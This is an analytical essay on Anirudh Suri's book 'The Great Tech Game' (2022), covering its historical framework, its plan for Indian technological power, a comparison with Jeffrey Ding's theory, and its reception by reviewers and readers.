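# Anirudh Suri's "The Great Tech Game" (2022): argument, framework and reception

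## The thesis and the historical case for it

In *The Great Tech Game: Shaping Geopolitics and the Destinies of Nations* (HarperCollins India, February 2022), the Indian venture capitalist Anirudh Suri argues that technology now decides which nations rise and which fall behind, as farming, trade and industry did before it. The title is his name for the contest among nations for technological, economic and geopolitical success. The book ends with a plan for India.

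Suri is the managing partner of India Internet Fund, a technology venture capital firm operating in India and the United States, and a nonresident scholar at the think tank Carnegie India. According to HarperCollins India's *HarperCollins Publishers India is proud to announce 'The Great Tech Game'* (2022), he previously worked for the Indian government, McKinsey in New York, Goldman Sachs in London and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in Washington. Carnegie India's profile, *Anirudh Suri*, also lists time at the China Institute of International Studies in Beijing and some study of Mandarin, which is relevant because he writes so much about the rivalry between the United States and China.

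The book has 556 pages, divided into five parts and sixteen chapters. According to readers' lists of its contents on Goodreads, part one draws lessons from history, part two covers the economic fortunes of nations, part three geopolitics, part four the rules that governments and large technology firms are fighting over, and part five society. Suri's own prose is publicly available in two excerpts, one on telegraph cables and one on alliances, and in long quotations in a February 2022 press article. For the older history, this section relies on summaries and reviews.

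### The original Great Game

The title echoes the "Great Game", the usual name for the nineteenth-century rivalry between the British and Russian empires over Central Asia, chiefly Afghanistan, Persia and Tibet. Both empires used diplomacy and military intervention to gain territory and influence there. Most accounts date the rivalry's end to 1907, when the two signed a convention that settled their claims. According to Eurasianet's *Central Asia's Catechism of Cliché*, Captain Arthur Conolly of the East India Company's Bengal Army first used the phrase in a private letter of 1840, but to describe Europe's supposed mission to civilise and Christianise the region. Sir John Kaye used it in print in 1851, and Rudyard Kipling's novel *Kim* popularised it in 1901.

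Some historians distrust the phrase "the Great Game". Yapp, in *The Legend of the Great Game*, cited it as an example of an attractive idea that enters political folklore without close scrutiny. *The Great Game* (2019), a paper from the University of Central Asia, argues that the famous explorers and adventurers had only marginal influence, and that the diplomatic record shows a much less dangerous rivalry than their accounts suggest.

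Suri takes from the name "Great Game" the picture of powers competing for what lies between them, but he expands the prize. Yash Gupte's review for the Pune International Centre, *The Great Tech Game*, describes a contest over "digital ecosystems, data and vital technologies" in addition to colonies, land and sea routes. Suri's larger change is to apply the phrase to every age, whereas Conolly's successors used it for one rivalry in one region. In his account, what was at stake in each age's great game determined how nations ranked.

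### From farming to technology

Suri set out the sequence at a talk in April 2022, and the summary by the Carnegie Endowment lists four games.

The first game was agricultural. People who grew surplus food could support others who did not farm, and a more complex society followed. The second was the trading game, in which the advantage lay with whoever controlled choke points, such as ports and straits, that goods had to pass through. Controlling one let its holder profit from the growth of everyone else's trade. The third game was industrial and colonial, which the powers of western Europe won, and the fourth is technology.

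Suri holds that each game influenced the next. The summary does not explain how, but a likely mechanism is that surplus gave people something to trade, and trade gave some of them the capital and sea routes they later used to build industries and empires. On this view, countries enter each new game with the advantages and disadvantages left by the last one. India entered the present game as a former colony. The Tribune's review, *'The Great Tech Game' for supremacy*, describes India as having missed the colonial and industrial game and been one of its victims.

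Suri argues by analogy from history to the present. Earlier games made some nations rich and put others under their control. Technology now has the role that surplus, choke points and factories once had, so nations should expect the same result again. *India must become a tech nation, not just a talent nation* (5 Dariya News, 2022) quotes Suri as writing that the Great Tech Game, like the earlier ones, will bring "a new set of opportunities and winners, but also challenges and losers". He concludes that a country needs a strategy before the winners and losers are settled, and he names five components of one, from talent to policy.

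Other descriptions of the book divide the games differently from the Carnegie summary, so their number is uncertain. The Tribune's reviewer treats agriculture and trade as a single game that began around 10,000 BC, followed by a game of colonisation and industrialisation from 1500 AD and then the rise of a modern American empire based on capitalism and technology. One Goodreads reader gives a chapter title, "The Great Agri and Trade Game", that fits the Tribune's division better. HarperCollins India's announcement lists agriculture, trade, industrialisation, colonisation and capitalism separately as forces that shaped geopolitics.

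The plan for India depends little on the number of great games, but that number affects how far the history can support the thesis. If the same past divides equally well into two, three or five games, the pattern is a way of arranging events and cannot be used to predict the next game. Khan (2022), in *Promises and Perils of Digital Transformation*, calls the great games a framework for analysing the historical context and estimating the scale of present change, which seems about right.

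Suri's categories also overlap, since agriculture, trade and industry all relied on technologies such as irrigation, ocean-going ships and steam engines. Digital networks may be new in that they reach into every sector at once and belong to a few firms and governments. That claim is narrower than the one on the book's cover and easier to defend, and Suri's most detailed case supports it fairly well.

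### Britain's telegraph cables

In the excerpt published by Scroll.in, Suri's historical example is Britain's control of the undersea telegraph. By his figures, one British firm, the Eastern Telegraph Company, made between half and two-thirds of the world's cables, and British owners had twenty-four of the roughly thirty ships that could lay them. Britain also controlled the latex used to wrap the wires, led the world in cable repairs and dominated the technical standards. It encouraged the United States and Germany to lay their cables in and around Britain, which put their messages under British control in wartime.

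The British also worried about their own lines, some of which crossed territory where France or Russia could tap or cut them. In 1866 a House of Commons committee advised against relying on one line or network controlled by several foreign governments for communication with India. By the start of the twentieth century Britain had laid its "All Red" routes, an exclusive system of cables between Britain and its colonies, and had developed an unmatched ability to disable its rivals' cables.

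Britain used that capacity in August 1914, when the cable ship *Alert* cut Germany's five Atlantic cables a day after Britain declared war. The cables ran to France, Spain and the Azores and onwards to the United States, and they stayed out of service for the rest of the war. Germany retaliated in 1917 by cutting cables that connected Britain, Portugal and Gibraltar.

Other governments had been learning the same lesson. From about 1894, American naval officers used Caribbean telegraph stations to track Spanish ships, and in 1896 Lieutenant William Kimball recommended cutting the cable between Manila and Hong Kong. After seeing what happened to Germany, the United States began building its own strategic network, which Suri argues supported American power in the middle of the twentieth century. He ends with China's Digital Silk Road, a programme to build digital infrastructure abroad, which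 he thinks has the same purpose.

The telegraph episode is good evidence that whoever controls a network can use other people's dependence on it against them, but much weaker evidence that technology determines which nations rise. Britain could dominate the telegraph because it already had factories, capital, a navy and colonies where the cables could come ashore. Suri's wording allows for this, since he writes that the network "helped reinforce" British military dominance and that geopolitics and technology were shaping each other. By his account, Britain's mastery of communications also lasted through both world wars, yet the United States still overtook Britain.

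Suri adds that France and Germany disliked depending on British goodwill, so they subsidised their own cable networks, and that all the great powers sped up the development of radio. He draws on Headrick, a historian of the telegraph, who argued that instant communication had made nervous governments even more anxious by 1914. A choke point gives every excluded country a reason to find a way round it, and the race to do so can leave all of them less safe.

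### Two possible futures

Suri worries about the same kind of dependence today, on a larger scale. This is called digital colonialism, the lasting dependence of countries poor in technology on the firms, platforms and rules of countries rich in it. In *The Great Tech Game*, Suri (2022) asks whether this is inevitable or whether new frameworks will emerge to govern relations between the two groups. HarperCollins India's announcement also raises the question of whether relations between the great powers will lead to digital cooperation under globally accepted standards or to a "digital Berlin Wall", with each side nationalising its technology.

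Guarding against one of these dangers can bring about the other. A government that fears digital colonialism will want to build its own platforms and keep its data at home, and if enough governments do so, they will have built the wall. Shared rules are the way to avoid both, which is presumably why Suri puts so much emphasis on who writes them. Gupte reports that the book warns of a gap between nations with the power to form standards and laws and those that must follow them. He also reports the book's hopeful alternative, a "Pax Technologica" in which technology brings peace and prosperity.

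Singh (2025), in *The Great Tech Game*, credits Suri with ranking countries as players such as the United States and China, rule-makers such as the European Union, rule-takers, and "subjects" that stay dependent and voiceless. Singh's note on Suri's education and career does not match Carnegie India's, which is a reason for some caution about the ranking. The ranking still shows what digital colonialism would mean in practice, since a country could have many internet users and no say over the terms on which they are connected.

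### Swing states and the comparison with China

The second excerpt, *How Ladakh and Doklam played into US' great tech game*, is about countries that do have some say. China has long kept American technology companies out, and the United States has more recently taken strict measures against Chinese ones. Suri argues that, with both home markets closed, the contest moves to "digital swing states", countries whose choice between American and Chinese technology could decide it. He takes the term from work at New America, an American think tank, whose method ranks Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico, India and Singapore highest.

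Suri is most interested in India, and he compares its position with China's in the 1970s, when President Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger drew China towards the United States. China was then poorer than the Soviet Union, resembled it in many ways, and had recently fought it, which made China an ideal partner for opening a second front on the Soviet border. India today is likewise poorer than its neighbour China, has things in common with it, and has had several face-offs with it on their disputed border.

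The outcome was not obvious in advance. Around 2014 and 2015, Suri recalls, Chinese technology firms were becoming some of the largest investors in Indian start-ups. Indian founders visited China instead of Silicon Valley and came back amazed at the scale, and their pitches began to draw analogies with Chinese companies. Then came the border clashes at Doklam and in Ladakh. India has since moved "quite deep into the US camp", and Suri rates this as highly as the Nixon–Kissinger achievement. (Whether India has really aligned itself so firmly is a question for the later record.)

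Suri welcomes the alliance, but he writes that India must think very carefully about what it will mean for the country's strategic autonomy, its freedom to choose its own partners and policies. He cites Shivshankar Menon, a former national security adviser, who argues that India should work closely with all the major powers. Suri expects alignments to shift again and wants India to be ready.

This excerpt is awkward evidence for the book's thesis. In Suri's telling, technology and investment were drawing India towards China until a quarrel over land reversed the movement. He leaves open whether the clashes caused India's turn or resulted from it, but the border dispute was a major factor on either reading. His parallel with the 1970s also concerns the balance of power. Nixon and Kissinger wanted a second front against the Soviet Union, and the reasons Suri gives do not include China's technology.

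His general statement about alliances is more careful, treating technology as one growing consideration among several. Governments used to choose allies for economic or security reasons, for their location, or for historical and cultural ties. He says a country may now also matter as a digital market, an advanced producer, or a source of critical materials. He thinks this explains why the United States has come to value India more relative to Pakistan, which mattered because it borders Afghanistan. He also expects partnerships to extend to intelligence and cyber operations, as the Quad (the United States, India, Japan and Australia) and AUKUS (Australia, Britain and the United States) have begun to do.

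### Main cause or one cause

Some statements of the thesis are stronger than others. HarperCollins India's announcement calls technology "arguably the next big shaper of geopolitics", while Gupte calls it the "driving and primary force" behind world power. The history supports the milder version. Suri looks at nations that won and points to the technology they had, but any successful power will have had some impressive technology. Showing that technology was the main cause would require looking at countries that led in the technology of their day and failed to rise.

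Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, examines such cases in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). The book offers a rival account of the same history, though it is not about Suri. Ding argues against the "leading sector" theory, which holds that a country that dominates innovation in a few new industries collects monopoly profits and so becomes the foremost economy. He argues that a country gets ahead by spreading a general-purpose technology widely. Such a technology keeps improving, has uses in most industries and combines well with other inventions. Electricity is the standard example. Spreading one takes decades and depends on what Ding calls skill infrastructure, the education and training that produce many competent engineers rather than a few brilliant ones.

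The first test is Britain, where cotton output surged after the invention of the spinning jenny and the water frame. But Wellisz (2024) explains in *Tomorrow's Electricity* that textiles accounted for only a small part of the later growth in productivity and income. Ding attributes that growth to the spread of machinery and the factory system across British industry. France trained elite engineers but failed to pass their knowledge on, whereas Britain had flexible apprenticeships and institutes where mechanics could attend evening lectures.

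The United States and Germany make a sharper contrast. German chemists made the breakthroughs, but American engineers broke chemical processes down into standard steps that any industry could use, and American factories adopted machine tools and electricity on a larger scale. *Diffusion, innovation and the tech-politics underlying power transitions* (Sharma and Goswami, 2025) cites Ding's figures that the American economy grew 5.3 times between 1870 and 1913 while the British economy grew 2.2 times, and that by 1912 the United States produced twice as much electricity per head as Germany and five times as much as Britain.

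Japan's experience suggests that technological leadership does not guarantee national success. In the 1980s Japan led in semiconductors and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. Its total factor productivity, the output it got from a given amount of labour and capital, grew by 2.4 per cent a year from 1983 to 1991 but by only 0.2 per cent a year in the 1990s. Meanwhile, the United States had put computers to use across far more of its economy.

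Ding's account also has weaknesses, which the roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) discusses. Daniel Drezner finds the theory persuasive about the past but of limited use for the future, since nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will prove general-purpose. Ding answers that patent data already give some indication. David Kang thinks Japan fell short for simpler reasons: it had far fewer people than the United States and put off economic reform. Ding replies that Japan's challenge was real, since its total output reached 71 per cent of the American level in the early 1990s. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether technology is destiny, and point out that not every country that spreads technology well becomes a dominant power, so doing so may be necessary for dominance but not sufficient.

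Wei and Solingen also think that Ding concentrates on domestic institutions and gives too little weight to a country's dependence on foreign platforms and standards. Suri has the advantage here, because his telegraph story is about dependence on foreign networks. Ding and Suri are partly explaining different things. Ding wants to know why some economies outgrow others over several decades, while Suri's best material shows how a state that controls a bottleneck can coerce the states that rely on it, even those with strong economies, as when Britain cut Germany's cables.

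Suri only partly fits the leading-sector side. In the passages that 5 Dariya News quotes, he wants India to be among the top five countries in several strategic technologies, an ambition that Ding considers overrated. But he also writes that technology and data "must permeate all sectors to boost productivity", which is close to Ding's own view. The two aims compete for money, and the case studies suggest that spreading technology across sectors does more for growth.

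Sharma and Goswami, of the Takshashila Institution in Bengaluru, think India must pay for both frontier research and training. Spreading technology that others have invented works well while trade is open and knowledge moves freely, but they argue that with trade barriers rising, India cannot count on buying what it needs.

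## The factors that make a technology power, and the plan for India

Suri thinks a country needs more than research and training. At his April 2022 talk, according to the Carnegie Endowment's summary, he named five components for winning the Great Tech Game: talent, capital, technology, strategy and policy. The summary does not define them, and the passages of the book quoted by 5 Dariya News do not list them together. His articles and interviews give a fair idea of what he means by each, but how the five fit together must partly be inferred.

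### The five components

Talent is the supply of people who can build technology and run the companies that sell it. A country gains most when it owns what they build. An engineer in Bengaluru who writes software for an American bank earns a salary and brings India some export income, but the bank owns the software. Gupte reports that Suri wants better education and reskilling, and incentives to keep innovators in the country. The pool of talent would also grow if women could compete on an equal footing. In an endorsement that HarperCollins India published with its announcement, Reshma Saujani, the founder of Girls Who Code, credits the book with arguing that they must be able to do so.

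Capital pays those people while they work on something that earns nothing yet. In the passages that 5 Dariya News quotes, Suri expects that building core technology will take India "several years or a couple of decades", so investors have to be willing to wait. Venture capital, where Suri works, often can't wait that long, because a typical fund has to repay its investors after about ten years. Governments and very profitable companies can wait longer. A successful technology also earns profits that pay for the next one. One Goodreads reader lists "the duopoly of technology and capital" among the book's topics, which suggests that Suri thinks the two reinforce each other.

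Technology makes more sense as a factor if Suri means owning it, since otherwise a country would seem to need technology to win at technology. *Destiny in a microchip*, his article for the Deccan Herald, cites a World Economic Forum report that says success in the digital economy depends on owning infrastructure, technologies, code and data rather than on the number of phones and connections. He suggests questions a government could ask about itself, such as who can cut off a region's digital access and who gets the most value from its data. Indians like to point out that theirs is the second- or third-largest smartphone market, and Suri replies that India was also once the largest colony, the "jewel in the crown" of the British Empire. An owner collects the profits and can refuse access, as Britain did with its cables.

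Strategy is the choice of which technologies to pursue and which to buy from others. Policy is the laws, public spending and institutions that put the choice into effect. Without a strategy, engineers and investors will tend to go wherever returns are quickest, and a strategy has no effect until policy carries it out. The panellists at the Carnegie talk also argued that a society with no strategy towards technology becomes uncertain and fearful about it, and that this fear can lead to bad policy.

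A government can use these five components as a checklist, and the publisher promises a roadmap that any country could follow. But Suri gives no weights, measures or thresholds for them in his articles and interviews, and neither Gupte nor Singh reports any from the book. So a government cannot use the list to judge whether a country with excellent engineers and little capital is better placed than one with ample capital and weak engineers, or how much research spending is enough. Suri could have included some kind of measure, since he borrows, for a different purpose, New America's method of ranking digital swing states.

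The list is also hard to test. Talent, capital and technology are resources, while strategy and policy are decisions about how to use them. If a country with plenty of engineers and money falls behind, anyone can say afterwards that its strategy was poor. To make the claim informative, Suri would have to say in advance what a good strategy contains.

### Data and public platforms

Suri also calls technology and data "factors of production", the economists' term for the basic inputs to everything an economy makes, traditionally land, labour and capital. He argues that data is now an input in every sector, including those that people don't usually think of as digital. A farmer with better records of soil, rainfall and prices, for example, may earn more from the same field. Suri therefore wants data and technology to spread beyond the technology industry, and worries about who owns them.

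Suri compares data to land. European powers claimed territory as *terra nullius*, land belonging to nobody, and he cites data experts who think technology firms are now making a similar "virtual land-grab". Gupte reports the more familiar comparison, in which data is the oil of the digital age. Both comparisons are misleading in one respect, because any number of firms can copy and use the same data, whereas only one owner can farm a field and a barrel of oil burns once. Keeping data inside the country therefore does not secure its value, most of which goes to whoever has the engineers and computers to learn from it. India would need talent and capital to benefit from its own data, and Suri's question about who owns the insights is more useful than either comparison.

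Digital public infrastructure is Suri's main example of a country keeping some control. It consists of shared digital systems for identity, payments and data that private firms can build on. India has Aadhaar, a national identity number, and the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which moves money instantly between bank accounts. Both are part of a wider set of systems called India Stack. By Gupte's account, Suri regards identity platforms, payment platforms and universal internet access as so basic that countries without them will be unable to compete. The economic reason is presumably that start-ups save money by using public systems to check customers' identities and take payments instead of building their own.

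In the Deccan Herald, Suri compares India Stack to Apple's iOS and Google's Android, as an operating system on which Indian and foreign companies could build applications. He writes that China exports hard digital infrastructure and that India could export soft, public digital infrastructure. Panellists at the Carnegie talk preferred to export particular applications. The comparison with Apple and Google is limited because they profit from their operating systems partly by controlling the app stores and taking a share of sales. An open public system can give India influence over standards, but foreign firms may still collect much of the profit from the applications that run on it, so India Stack only partly meets Suri's own test of ownership.

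### Governments, large firms and values

Large technology firms complicate the checklist because they hold much of the world's talent, capital and technology but are not countries. HarperCollins India's announcement describes managing the roles of "state and non-state actors" as a particularly challenging part of the contest. Suri asks whether these firms' wealth will become wealth for nations. A few platforms have gathered an unprecedented share of wealth, and he expects technology to create new types of work but also to cause structural unemployment, the lasting kind that arises when workers' skills no longer match the jobs available.

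Part four of the book covers what one Goodreads reader calls the tug of war between governments and these firms. Readers mention India's dispute with WhatsApp. They also mention Alibaba founder Jack Ma's disappearance from public view and Zhang Yiming's decision to step down as chief executive of ByteDance, both in China. The Chinese government was dealing with domestic companies, while India faced an American service that much of its population used every day. A government has more leverage over home-grown firms, which is another argument for ownership, but treating successful founders harshly may discourage the next ones.

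Suri is fairly optimistic that governments can resist the large technology firms. He writes that countries such as India are already doing so and have a wide range of tools. He wants governments to lead with better rules on data, and he offers India's identity-based data systems as a fairer model of ownership. He also hopes that competition will push some firms to reject extractive relationships, that movements against inequality will take up the cause, and that blockchain and "web3" (proposals for an internet with less central control) will provide other ways to manage data. The rules on data are the strongest of these ideas because governments can write them. Companies seldom give up profitable data unless customers or regulators give them a reason to, and Suri does not explain why competition alone would be enough.

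Suri and the Carnegie panellists believe that technology carries its makers' values, which would make the struggle over rules more important. The panellists added that old values can persist through new technologies. According to Singh, the book's main worry is that China's exports of facial recognition, surveillance tools and platforms that support censorship will make authoritarian models the standard unless democracies act. On this view, a country that imports a system also adopts its makers' decisions about privacy and speech.

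Suri's remedy is public debate about values such as freedom, privacy and openness, followed by technology designed to match them. He calls this a whole-of-society effort that government cannot carry out alone. In July 2022, the Bangalore International Centre (2022) held a panel on India's game plan, and its agenda included the values behind the design, use and governance of technology. The argument applies equally to technology made in India, since an Indian identity system will reflect the priorities of the officials and engineers who built it, which may differ from the public's. Gupte reports that Suri wants Aadhaar and UPI to stay secure and inclusive, which national ownership does not guarantee.

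### India in 2022

Suri applied the five components to India in an interview for StratNews Global's *India Must Be Early In Tech Innovation Waves Like BioTech, ClimateTech*. He argued that India had "a lot of talent and capital" but lacked technology, policy and strategy. India had about a hundred unicorns at the time, which are private start-ups that investors value at a billion dollars or more. Suri said that their combined bank balances would be smaller than that of a single big technology firm.

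He was comparing cash, which is a harsher test than valuation. A hundred unicorns are together valued at $100 billion or more, but a valuation is only an estimate of what a company may turn out to be worth. A firm with a large cash reserve can fund research that might fail, build data centres and buy promising rivals for years without raising money.

The comparison fits poorly with his claim that India had capital. If all its leading start-ups together had less to spend than one foreign competitor, India was short of capital for an international contest. Perhaps Suri meant that India had enough money but was spending too little of it on research, which would fit his call for a "well-funded ecosystem" of fundamental science. There is a similar doubt about talent, which the Carnegie panellists counted among India's strengths and then recommended reskilling. Suri could have set thresholds for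 how much capital and talent was enough.

If India already has engineers and investors, as Suri argues, training more engineers will not solve the problem, because many of them will end up working for foreign companies. The government would first need to choose a few fields, then fund research in them and change the rules so that engineers and investors had good reasons to enter. Indian-owned technology would come later, perhaps much later. The panellists also pointed to poor digital infrastructure in rural areas and too little attention to research and development. Suri answered that India should use policy to leapfrog in every area instead of advancing in patches.

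### The plan

The book closes by advising that India "must become a tech nation, not just a talent nation". Suri wants India to move beyond labour arbitrage, the practice of profiting from the gap between Indian wages and those in richer countries. An outsourcing company that relies on this gap usually has to hire more people to grow, and its advantage shrinks as Indian wages rise. His alternative, which he calls technology arbitrage, is to earn money from unique technology that India owns. The owner of a chip design or a drug patent can license it many times at little extra cost.

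Suri writes that India should keep its lead in higher-value IT services and also excel in manufacturing that relies on software. He says the government's "Make in India" manufacturing campaign needs a "Code in India" programme beside it.

Suri's most ambitious goal is for India to join the "Circle of Five" in several strategic technology sectors. He says that only then will "greater value accrue to its companies and its people". The passage that 5 Dariya News quotes does not define "Circle of Five", but he applies it sector by sector, so it probably means the five leading countries in a given technology rather than a fixed group of five powers. He does not explain why fifth place would be good enough. In industries where one or two suppliers take most of the profit, the fifth-ranked country may get little for its investment, though it might still gain some security from having its own supply.

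Suri suggests that India build a global niche in software that customers rent over the internet, deeper layers of software, and innovation in agriculture, education and healthcare. He advises against merely reacting to competitors in large existing markets such as the consumer internet. In the interview with StratNews Global, he urged India to be early in biotechnology and climate technology rather than always catching up. Entering early is attractive because no foreign giant yet dominates the field. But as Drezner objected to Ding's theory, nobody knows in advance which technologies will matter most.

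Singh's account of the book adds semiconductors, cybersecurity, AI and cloud computing, which India must develop at home or risk becoming a digital colony. Cyber and space defence bring the list to about a dozen fields. Suri says that India must make "calculated bets", which requires choosing among these fields, but he offers no rule for deciding which to leave to others. This is the largest gap in the plan, given that he considers strategy one of the things India lacks.

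Suri also proposes building digital entrepots within India, along the lines of Singapore or Estonia. An entrepot is a port that grows rich by handling other people's trade, and the book's historical chapters discuss their rise. A digital one would attract talent and capital from abroad through governance and rules suited to technology companies. The models are not easy to copy, because Singapore and Estonia are small sovereign states that write their own laws, whereas an Indian city would need the national government to grant it exemptions or reform the rules for everyone. The idea also partly conflicts with Suri's wish for technology to reach all sectors, because the most mobile engineers and investors would gather in a few privileged places.

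His advice on defence follows from the same concern with dependence. He says India should build defensive and offensive cyber capabilities, partly to deter crippling attacks, and should strengthen its position in space and revise its military doctrine as the tools of war change. The Carnegie panellists had in mind a recent cyberattack on northern India during the 2020 standoff in Ladakh. Suri also wants India to protect its undersea cables, data centres and cloud networks through ordinary diplomacy as well as technical means. India does not control the far end of a cable to another country, so this part of the plan depends on good relations abroad, however much technology India owns.

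### Making the rules

Singh describes a further ambition for India, to rise from rule-taker to rule-maker in a ranking he credits to Suri. He also credits Suri with the idea of "digital non-alignment", which recalls the countries that joined neither side in the Cold War. In Singh's account, Suri urges Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia to form coalitions, claim control of their digital affairs and refuse a straight choice between Washington and Beijing. Singh is the only source for both ideas. Neither appears in Suri's Deccan Herald article or in the passages that 5 Dariya News quotes, so both are best treated as Singh's report of the book.

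Suri welcomes India's move towards the United States, so it would be surprising if he advised India to be non-aligned. Non-alignment is less surprising as advice to other regions, and even for India it overlaps with his concern for strategic autonomy. In Gupte's more moderate account, Suri regards partnerships as essential because no country can master every technology, and he wants India to use them to secure supplies and influence global standards.

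If Singh has the ranking right, it also qualifies Suri's dismissal of user numbers. The European Union is ranked as a rule-maker because of its regulatory power, and much of that power comes from the size of its market, since foreign companies would lose too much business by leaving. Having hundreds of millions of internet users does not make India an owner of technology, but it gives the government bargaining power while the country tries to become one.

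## What reviewers, panellists and readers made of it

Most people who have written about *The Great Tech Game* liked it, but much of the praise was part of the book's promotion. Independent criticism is scarce. The Book Review, an Indian literary magazine, the Tribune, a newspaper, a think tank and a website all covered it. No academic journal appears to have done so, so Suri's history and economics have probably not been checked as closely as a scholarly book's would be.

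### Endorsements and publicity

The earliest praise came in six endorsements in HarperCollins India's announcement of 20 January 2022, about a month before publication. Adam Grant, an American psychologist and bestselling author, called the book "a thoughtful analysis", and K. VijayRaghavan, then the Indian government's principal scientific adviser, called it "an inspiring read". Shivshankar Menon, whom the book cites on strategic autonomy, praised it as "jargon-free and accessible". C. Raja Mohan, then director of the Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore, wrote that Suri makes sense of the fault lines emerging between citizens, companies, states and the global system.

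None of these is an independent review. Publishers choose which endorsements to print and often shorten them, and endorsers write to recommend a book, not to criticise it. The endorsements show that senior people in Indian policy and business were willing to be associated with Suri's book, but they give little support to its argument, because nearly all the endorsers praise its subject, range or style. Only Reshma Saujani backs a particular claim, the one about women.

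Some news outlets then used the word "review" for material that was closer to publicity. ThePrint's *New book provides insight on how nations need digital fair play* reprinted five of the six endorsements, leaving out Saujani's, and called them "peer reviews", a term that normally means assessments by independent experts. ThePrint was also hosting the book's release. Lokmat Times labelled an article from the news agency IANS "Book Review", having published it automatically from a feed. The full text, also carried by 5 Dariya News, repeats much of the publisher's description almost word for word and then quotes Suri at length. It is a valuable record of what he wrote, but its author does not consider whether he is right.

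### Signed reviews

The signed reviews are better evidence, though two of the four are mostly summary. Yash Gupte, a research associate at the Pune International Centre, calls the book "a cautionary tale as well as a manual" and raises no objections to it. Some of the advice Gupte reports is too general to disagree with, for example that India should balance innovation against accountability and use its own advantages rather than copy other countries.

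The Tribune's reviewer praises Suri for combining "five booklets in one coherent narrative" and lightening a subject that many people would find tedious. The review ends by asking whether India's talent alone can make it the winner. This restates Suri's own argument, since he says it can't in both the book and his interview with StratNews Global. A harder question would have been how India can turn its talent into technology that it owns while foreign firms pay its best engineers more.

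Aasim Khan, who reviewed the book for The Book Review in May 2022, thinks Suri's background in finance led him to write it, perhaps for other people in finance who are curious about wider issues. Khan considers it a good overview of a new form of capitalism, one that avoids "going too much into debates that inevitably surround such topics". The remark could be praise for a brisk book or a mild complaint. Either way, a reader who sees only one side of a debate can't tell how secure the thesis is.

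The telegraph excerpt in Scroll.in supports Khan's point. Suri claims that the telegraph race helped bring Europe to the brink of war in 1914. He relies on Headrick for this and mentions no historian who disagrees, although the causes of the First World War are among the most disputed subjects in modern history. The excerpt on alliances is better because Suri presents Menon's view alongside his own.

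Daljeet Singh gave the book five stars in Samvada World in July 2025 and called its framework groundbreaking. Singh, who has a degree in computer science, warns that technical readers may want more on how blockchain, web3 and generative AI work. The book came out nine months before ChatGPT, so it is unfair to expect much on generative AI. The point about blockchain and web3 is stronger, because nobody can judge Suri's hopes for them without knowing how they work. But more detail would have made the book harder to read. Menon and many ordinary readers liked how easy it was to follow, and one biotechnology student on Goodreads already had trouble with the more advanced passages.

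Singh also raises a more serious criticism, writing that some critics might find Suri too optimistic about state-led strategies and say he overlooks the complexity of democratic policymaking and the resistance of established businesses. Singh does not quite adopt this view and soon returns to praise, but it points to a real weakness. Suri wants India to stop relying on cheap engineering labour, but some of India's largest companies have grown by selling it. If the government funded research and start-ups that competed for the same engineers, wages would rise and those companies would have a reason to object.

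The plan would also need to survive changes of government, since the couple of decades Suri allows for it would include about four general elections. He calls managing the transition "one of the biggest challenges facing government and society", but in the passages that 5 Dariya News quotes, he does not identify who would lose from his plan or explain how a government could win them over.

### The Carnegie India discussion

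Carnegie India held a discussion of the book at the India International Centre on 18 April 2022. Rudra Chaudhuri, Carnegie India's director, moderated. Suri's fellow panellists were Mohan Kumar, a former ambassador to France; Jahnavi Phalkey, the founding director of Science Gallery Bengaluru and author of a book on big science in twentieth-century India; and Rajan Anandan, a managing director at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. The Carnegie Endowment's *Book Talk* (2022), a published summary written by a research intern, attributes most points only to "panelists" or "participants", so readers can rarely tell who made a point or whether the others agreed.

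Carnegie India was hosting one of its own scholars, so a friendly reception was likely, and the summary records no challenge to the thesis itself. But the panellists disagreed with Suri more specifically than most reviewers did.

They disagreed with Suri most clearly about exports. Suri would offer all of India Stack to other countries, while they wanted India to develop specific applications, which would then find markets abroad on their own.

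The summary does not give the panellists' reasons, but some are easy to guess. A government that adopted India Stack would spend years rebuilding its identity and payment systems on a foreign design, which could raise the same fear of foreign dependence that Suri has for India. A bank or hospital can buy a single application and drop it if it works poorly. Suri's approach does have the advantage that Indian companies would find it easier to sell to a country that already used Indian standards. India could try both, but the panellists' advice seems safer because it does not depend on persuading foreign governments first.

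The panellists also argued that society's values should shape technology, not only the reverse. Suri agrees, but this fits awkwardly with the H. G. Wells line that opens his book, "Adapt or perish". A country that imports most of its technology has to adapt a lot. It can choose between suppliers and regulate them, but it has little influence over how the technology is originally designed. The panellists' hope therefore depends partly on India doing more of its own research, which they also recommended.

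They were more positive about India's present position than Suri was in the Deccan Herald. They counted its internet users, talent, entrepreneurs and IT services among its strengths, and thought it was becoming a dominant power in niches such as agriculture, financial technology and health. They thought India had innovated in pockets and now needed to spread digital technology to the whole country, which is close to Ding's view of how nations get ahead.

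### Readers on Goodreads

At first glance, ordinary readers seem to have been enthusiastic. On 31 March 2026, the book had 131 ratings on Goodreads, with an average of about 4.4. There were 74 five-star ratings and 44 four-star ratings, and only four readers gave it one or two stars.

The timing and source of the reviews make these figures less impressive. Of the thirty reviews displayed on the page, twenty-seven date from March or April 2022, soon after publication. One reader thanks an account called @sma_reviews for the review copy, and two others tag the publisher. NetGalley, through which publishers give reviewers digital copies, also listed the book. People who receive free copies can be honest, but they are a poor sample of everyone who might read a long book about geopolitics.

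Some of the reviews also look careless. Two call the book "The Great Teach Game", and another describes it as fictional. A review from November 2022 repeats whole sentences from three reviews published the previous March. Another calls Suri a "technological know-how assignment capitalist", apparently because someone ran "technology venture capitalist" through a synonym tool.

The content of the reader reviews is more useful than their star ratings. Many readers with no background in the subject could follow the book, which supports Menon's description of it. Some reviews also include details that the signed reviews leave out. For example, two report that Suri names climate and biotechnology as the forces that could disrupt the Great Tech Game, which helps explain why he urges India to enter both fields early.

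### Chopra's objections

Rajiv Chopra posted the harshest review on the page in March 2025. Chopra finds the book readable and likes its phrase "the Great Tech Divergence" for the growing differences between countries, but thinks Suri gives up on analysis after the early sections and crams the later ones with facts, many of them irrelevant. Chopra calls the result "an information dump with little or no analysis".

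Chopra is wrong to imply that Suri doesn't say what holds India back or what it can do to develop faster. Suri closes with a plan for India, which several other Goodreads readers noticed. A stronger complaint would have been that the plan lacks priorities.

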